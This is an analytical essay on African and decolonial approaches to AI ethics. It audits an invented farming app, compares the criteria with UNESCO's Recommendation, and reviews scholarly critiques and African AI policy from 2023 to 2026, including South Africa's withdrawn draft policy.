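Suppose a Dutch company builds an app that tells Kenyan maize farmers when to plant and how to treat diseased crops. The company and the details below are invented, but the questions are shortened from the chapter's.

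| Question | Answer for the invented app | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developers consider local languages, beliefs and values? | The app works in English and Swahili, but not in Kikuyu or Luo. | The languages are easy to check. Whether the team "considered" local values is not. |
| Did they consider local data, and do local people own and control the data? | The company used Kenyan rainfall records and farmers' photos of leaves. It owns the photos and stores them in Ireland. | Contracts show who owns the photos, and technical records show where they are. |
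| Did they use local expertise or, where there was none, help to develop it? | Two Kenyan agronomists gave advice, but Dutch engineers made the decisions. | Staff records show who took part, but not how much influence they had. |
| If they mine local resources, do they share the benefits fairly? | The company mines nothing, though its servers contain minerals from many countries. | Very little, because the company may not know where its suppliers bought the minerals. |
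| Did they include community voices and representation? | Forty farmers attended two workshops, and nearly all were men. | Attendance lists show who came. Design records may show whether anything changed. |
| Do local experts and workers receive fair pay? | Kenyans who label the photos earn twice the minimum wage but a fifth of their Dutch colleagues' pay. | Payrolls show the wages, but "fair" needs a benchmark. |

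It is hard to say whether this app passes, because the questions have no weights and there is no pass mark. One auditor could reject the app because the company owns the farmers' photos, while another could approve it because the wages are good by local standards. Some of the wording is also lenient. A company that considered adding Kikuyu but decided against it could truthfully answer yes to part of the language question.

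None of the six questions concerns whether the advice is correct, so an app could do well on all of them and still tell farmers to plant too early. The EU's requirement of technical robustness, which the editors want to keep, should catch that failure. But the editors do not explain how to choose between a foreign-owned app that gives good advice and a Kenyan-owned one that gives worse advice. This choice could easily arise. In another chapter, the Senegalese computer scientist Seydina Moussa Ndiaye discusses how scarce data, weak infrastructure and limited expertise can raise doubts about AI developed entirely within Africa.

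The questions would still be useful to a buyer. A Kenyan county government, for example, could ask to see the data contract and wage rates before paying for the app, and set its own minimum standard for each.

### Whose data sovereignty?

The authors recommend systems that keep data stored, processed and owned in the country or community where it was collected. They acknowledge that this is difficult in practice because many African organisations rely on cloud storage from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Moving the servers would not necessarily transfer control, because US law allows the authorities to demand data from American cloud companies even when they store it abroad.

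Local storage can also help a government watch its own citizens, since police can usually reach a server in their own capital more easily than one in Dublin. The chapter does not address this danger, although Eke and Wakunuma mentioned reports of Ugandan government surveillance in the 2023 book. The chapter says that control over data empowers "citizens and nations", as if the two always had the same interests. If the invented company moved its photos from Ireland to Nairobi, farmers would gain control only if Kenyan law let them decide who could use the photos.

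UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) handles this better. It allows states to regulate data generated in or passing through their territory, provided they respect international law and the right to privacy. It also rules out using AI for mass surveillance. These are only recommendations, but a similar condition would make the editors' criterion of data sovereignty much safer.

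### Does UNESCO already cover decoloniality?

Eke and colleagues claim that no existing policy framework, including UNESCO's Recommendation and the EU AI Act, covers decoloniality. This is literally true of the Recommendation, which does not contain the words "colonial" or "decolonial", but much of the substance of decoloniality does appear in it.

In the preamble to its recommendation, UNESCO acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate, which risks neglecting local knowledge. Later provisions match most of the five criteria. UNESCO says member states should promote diverse development teams and datasets, meaningful participation by marginalised groups, and AI with locally relevant content in many languages. It also says they should respect Indigenous peoples' governance of their own data. It holds that the most technologically advanced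 countries have a duty of solidarity with the least advanced, and that nobody should take advantage of a country's lack of infrastructure, skills or laws. It also recommends research into how well different ethical frameworks suit different cultures.

The match is weaker on minerals and labour. UNESCO wants governments and companies to assess the environmental effects of extracting raw materials, but it does not call for sharing the profits with local communities. Its ethical impact assessments include labour rights but do not single out data labellers. It also does not attribute current inequalities to colonial rule.

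Decoloniality therefore adds a historical diagnosis and a sharper focus on who profits, but UNESCO's member states had already formally supported most of the practical demands. This weakens the claim to novelty, though it could help the editors politically, because an African government could present many of their criteria as ways to carry out commitments that other countries have already accepted.

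### The authors' reservations

The authors say that they are not offering a full framework for trustworthy AI in Africa, and they concede that diversity metrics could become a box-ticking exercise. They also list the lack of a defined way to achieve decoloniality as an obstacle, because people interpret the idea differently and local and international interests may conflict. The chapter is their attempt to start filling that gap. The worked example suggests that the next step would be minimum standards for particular uses, such as farming or health care, where people can agree more easily on what counts as good performance.

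Eke and colleagues also anticipate the charge that decoloniality merely replaces Western dogma with an African one. In reply, they draw on the sociologist Ramón Grosfoguel, who criticises both Eurocentric and "Third World" fundamentalism for assuming that only one tradition of knowledge leads to truth. They therefore accept that ideas from the Global North can be valid, but want people designing AI for Africa to prioritise African needs, languages and values.

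This answers the charge of dogmatism, but it does not settle conflicts between values. In the first book, Ruttkamp-Bloem proposed that cultural interpretations stay within international law, and UNESCO gives universal human rights precedence over local customs. The editors also want regulation that upholds human rights, so they could adopt the same rule. They would then have to drop or at least qualify their expectation that collective privacy will take priority over individual privacy.

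## How scholars and governments have responded, 2023 to 2026

The two books seem to have drawn little direct criticism. Northumbria University's entry for the 2025 introduction by Eke and colleagues lists five citations of the decoloniality chapter in Scopus, an index of academic literature. That is too few to show whether the chapter's criteria are widely used. There is more debate about whether an African AI ethics is workable at all, and whether any government is using one.

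In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Kinfe Yilma (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, comes closest to answering the editors. He cites their 2023 introduction as an example of the complaint about Western AI ethics. He treats the claim of epistemic injustice as widely accepted and doesn't try to prove it. He disagrees about the remedy, because he thinks that Ubuntu is too unclear to provide one and that African governments have barely tried to use it.

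### Could AI weaken African values?

Samuel Segun, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance in Cape Town, argues in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024) that the way companies use AI endangers communal relationships and human dignity, two values central to most accounts of sub-Saharan ethics. He adopts Metz's account of dignity, in which communal relationships involve identity (thinking of oneself as part of a "we") and solidarity (caring about other people's good). In this account, harming someone includes damaging their capacity for such relationships. Segun does not discuss the 2023 book.

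Segun describes two ways in which AI does this. Some systems introduce harmful values, as when a social media feed designed to hold people's attention isolates them. Others lack values or context that matter where people use them. In October 2020, for example, Nigerians protesting against police abuses posted photos and videos on Facebook, and its automated moderation flagged the images as false and deleted them. Facebook had developed this moderation in response to disinformation around the 2016 US election, and it unintentionally silenced protesters in another country.

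His evidence for the first kind of harm is weaker. He cites a finding that depression is three times as common among young adults on social media, but this correlation doesn't show that social media caused the depression, let alone that it eroded communal life in Africa. He also cites a survey in which younger Africans were more likely than older ones to go online, but this doesn't show whether they have become more individualistic. The Nigerian protesters used social media to organise, so it can also build solidarity.

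Segun's most distinctive example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that software cannot judge a person's capacity to relate well to others, and that a score based on past data leaves too little room for forgiveness and reconciliation. This objection goes beyond the usual demand for fairness, because it would apply even if the tool were equally accurate for every racial group. Some Western critics also object to judging individuals by statistics, but for a different reason.

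If the profit motive is the main problem, as Segun believes, better guidelines may not change much. He does not draw that conclusion and ends by calling for an African AI ethics framework, leaving how to build its values into products for future research. A company that treats ethics as an afterthought could treat an African framework the same way. His diagnosis better supports binding rules, for example on targeted advertising.

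### Is Ubuntu too vague to guide design?

Yilma doubts that Ubuntu could support such a framework. He points out that scholars describe it with words such as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, which are broad and not obviously African. In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate values, although people usually regard Ubuntu as communitarian. It also listed freedom from discrimination, which is already in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

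Yilma sees no clear way to use "a person is a person through others" to decide how a system should work. This matters for engineers who practise value-sensitive design, a method of turning moral values into technical requirements, because they need to know what a value means in practice before they can build it into a product.

He also doubts that Ubuntu is African in any broad sense. Even its supporters concede that it is mainly a southern African idea, and Metz's definition of African ethics leaves out the Arab north. In South Africa, Ubuntu appeared in the interim constitution of 1993 but not in the final one, and Yilma cites attacks on African migrants there as evidence that people do not live by it. He draws on "The End of Ubuntu" (2013), in which the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that industrialisation and modernity had displaced the traditional setting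 in which Ubuntu made sense. Metz replied in 2014 that scholars and politicians had only begun to work out what Ubuntu could offer a modern society.

The evidence about migrants is a poor argument against Ubuntu as an ideal, just as racism in Europe is a poor argument against equality. Yilma also defines African perspectives very narrowly, as values "unique to communities in the continent". Few Western values would count as Western by that test. Segun more sensibly treats relational ethics as African in the way that gridiron football is American, even though people elsewhere play it too.

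The charge of vagueness is more serious, but it applies to other values too. Fairness was vague until researchers proposed statistical definitions, some of which conflict. South African judges have done similar work on Ubuntu. Several relied on it when the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, and the court has continued to invoke it under the final constitution. An imprecise value can therefore guide decisions if an institution applies it case by case and explains its reasons, though no comparable institution has yet done this for AI.

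Metz's version is also more definite than the proverb. Suppose a lending app messages a borrower's relatives whenever a payment is late. Under his principle, the messages would be wrong because they deliberately create ill will between people, even if they increased repayments. Developers could apply the principle here, since an auditor could check whether the app sends such messages. But the example doesn't show that developers need the principle, because a strict privacy rule would also forbid the messages. Metz himself has argued that African norms count against programming AI to maximise utility.

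The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a more practical proposal from some scholars for an Ubuntu-based data commons, in which a community governs data cooperatively as a shared resource instead of selling it as a commodity. This is close to a testable requirement, because an auditor could check who votes on the use of the data and who receives any income. The article also discusses Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who warn from an African feminist perspective that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu may reproduce marginalisation. A data commons in which only male elders voted would be an example. Anyone who turns Ubuntu into requirements will therefore have to decide whose interpretation to use.

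### The African Union

Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, trace the African Union's efforts to agree on a common position on AI. Its technology ministers asked for a working group in 2019, but progress was slow until the United Nations began negotiating its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. Officials then wrote most of the Continental AI Strategy between April and July 2024, and the AU's foreign ministers adopted it that July. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU Commission, told the ministers that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in the UN talks.

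Under the strategy, future AI ethics guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". Yilma objects that respecting a value could mean merely leaving it alone. The definition is also contentious because it ranks the community above the individual, which moderate communitarians such as Gyekye would not accept. The strategy creates no enforceable duty to follow Ubuntu, and the guidelines are a goal for 2030. Still, Yilma goes too far when he concludes that no national or continental initiative except Benin's refers to Ubuntu, since he quotes this passage himself.

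In a white paper early in 2024, an expert panel supported by the AU's development agency proposed to define an African AI ethics and advance it internationally. The panel also urged governments to bring the UNESCO Recommendation into national law. Yilma considers these two aims contradictory, though a country could do both. The foreign ministers' later strategy did not try to define an African AI ethics.

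An official from the development agency later wrote the epilogue to *Trustworthy AI*. Ndiaye, who wrote one of its chapters, helped draft the continental strategy. The editors and the policymakers therefore knew some of the same people, but this is not evidence that the editors influenced the strategy, which came out eight months before the second book.

The strategy may encourage governments to look outside Africa for models. According to Yilma and Wodajo, its drafters recommended considering best practices such as the EU AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a British AI regulation. Canada had not enacted its bill, and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation. A few months before the AU adopted the strategy, AU officials and the drafters met the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to exchange ideas for it.

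In April 2025 nearly every African Union member signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali. The signatories endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel to promote "contextually relevant, evidence-based research" and inform policymakers. They also announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from public, private and philanthropic sources. The declaration is a political pledge that does not give African values legal force, and the $60 billion is a target that may not be met.

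The African Commission has made little more progress on defining those values. Its experts named interconnectedness, solidarity, communality and respect as core African values in a draft study of AI, published for comment in April 2025. But as Yilma notes, they left "African stakeholders" to work out which values AI systems should embody, and gave the public only a month to respond.

### National strategies and draft laws

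Yilma also examined the five national strategies that African governments had published in English:

- **Mauritius (2018)** used policies from mainly OECD countries as benchmarks and called for a code of ethics without saying who would write it. This supports leaving the strategy out of the 2019 review of 84 guidelines.
- **Egypt (2019)** promised to help coordinate African and Arab positions. In a separate charter in 2023 it adopted five familiar principles, including fairness and transparency.
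- **Ghana (2022)** planned to circulate guidance from bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO.
- **Rwanda (2023)** promised practical ethical guidelines and wanted to influence international principles, but did not mention Ubuntu.
- **Benin (2023)** wanted future legislation to reflect concepts including people, the planet, peace and solidarity.

Yilma treats Benin as the exception because these concepts resemble Ubuntu, but they more likely come from the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which is organised around people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnership. Benin's list includes the first four. Most of the rest, including transparency, justice and fairness, privacy, and solidarity, closely matches the principles that Jobin and colleagues found in the 84 guidelines. Benin's list, the best example of Ubuntu in a national strategy, may therefore be a combination of two international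 lists.

Yilma's sample of five strategies is small and excludes those available only in French, such as Senegal's and Algeria's. But Ogoh, Eke and Stahl, two of whom are among the editors, reached a similar conclusion about North Africa in an article. Yilma and Wodajo report that the three studied six countries there and found that governance was increasingly aligned with Europe and North America. This supports the editors' worry about imported standards and suggests their alternative has had little effect on governments in the region.

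Draft laws could create binding duties, but so far they draw more on EU law than on Ubuntu. Ethiopia's 2025 draft follows the EU AI Act in banning some AI systems and sorting others by risk, and it would impose criminal penalties. The Ethiopian AI Institute would enforce the law, but it also develops and sells AI products, so it could end up regulating its competitors. Morocco has proposed a law that would set up a regulator.

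### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa's draft policy came closer to what the editors want. In the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), officials proposed "localized ethical standards" consistent with international norms. They wanted AI to translate between the country's 12 official languages and help preserve indigenous culture, and they wanted rules on international data transfers to prevent the "perpetuation of colonial-era data extraction practices", a concern close to the editors' idea of decoloniality. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *Why you need to engage and comment on the draft South Africa*, describes the draft as an attempt to align with Ubuntu.

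The officials planned an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, among other bodies. But they left securing the money until the plan's second year, and the document was only a nonbinding draft for public comment. They were also inconsistent about data, calling for strict enforcement of the country's privacy law while writing that local personal data "must be treated as a public good". That wording could be used to override individual privacy in the name of the community.

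The government published the draft on 10 April 2026 and announced its withdrawal 16 days later. According to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), News24 journalists had found that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist, and the references appeared to be AI hallucinations. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes the minister, Solly Malatsi, as saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". He formally withdrew the draft in June.

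South Africa's replacement AI policy is late. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that it is due before the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that the officials redrafting it told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that they had no mandate to discuss it. Members of parliament are considering a dedicated AI law instead. The invented references are a reason to ask how much research goes into official statements about local values, though they have no bearing on whether Ubuntu is a good guide to AI.

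### Representation and capacity

Africans are better represented in global bodies than they were in the guidelines of 2019. Yilma notes that six of the 24 experts who drafted the UNESCO Recommendation were African, which is roughly Africa's share of UN member states. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and the UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel has 40 seats, with at most two members of any nationality, so the United States and China cannot fill it with their own experts.

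More seats for African experts don't necessarily lead to results that reflect African ethics. Yilma and Wodajo point out that the two new bodies were the compact's main outcomes on AI, and that the text barely included the African "cultures, beliefs and values" that Mahamat had wanted to defend. African experts may also use their seats to press for funding or training, which many of their governments consider more urgent.

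Those governments have a point, because a country that depends on foreign computing power and has few AI engineers cannot do much to make systems reflect its values. Yilma and Wodajo describe a study in which Mulford, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro examined AI for detecting hate speech in Ethiopia and documented the limits of large language models in languages with little training data. A developer who accepts Ubuntu would still need text in those languages and people to label it.

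However, computing power and data would not solve every problem. In the same collection, Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczynska examined Worldcoin, a company that scanned Kenyans' eyes to create digital identities, and found several breaches of Kenya's Data Protection Act. Kenya already had a suitable law, but its institutions struggled to enforce it, including over the deletion of data. It needed better-resourced regulators more than data centres. Similarly, having its own supercomputer in 2020 would not have enabled Nigeria to stop Facebook from deleting the protesters' posts.

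In *AI "Ethics Shopping" and "Governance Shrinking" in Africa*, Nkwo and Adamu suggest that African governments and Western-led companies may be engaged in "ethics shopping", which usually means choosing whichever principles suit what one already wants to do. They think this has weakened governance. Theirs is an opinion piece, but the risk is plausible where enforcement is so weak that a government can praise Ubuntu without having to change a contract or fund a regulator.

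Postponing the ethical questions until the capacity exists would still be a mistake. A government that invites a foreign company to build a data centre has to decide who will own the data, who can inspect it and whether local engineers will learn to run the system. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.
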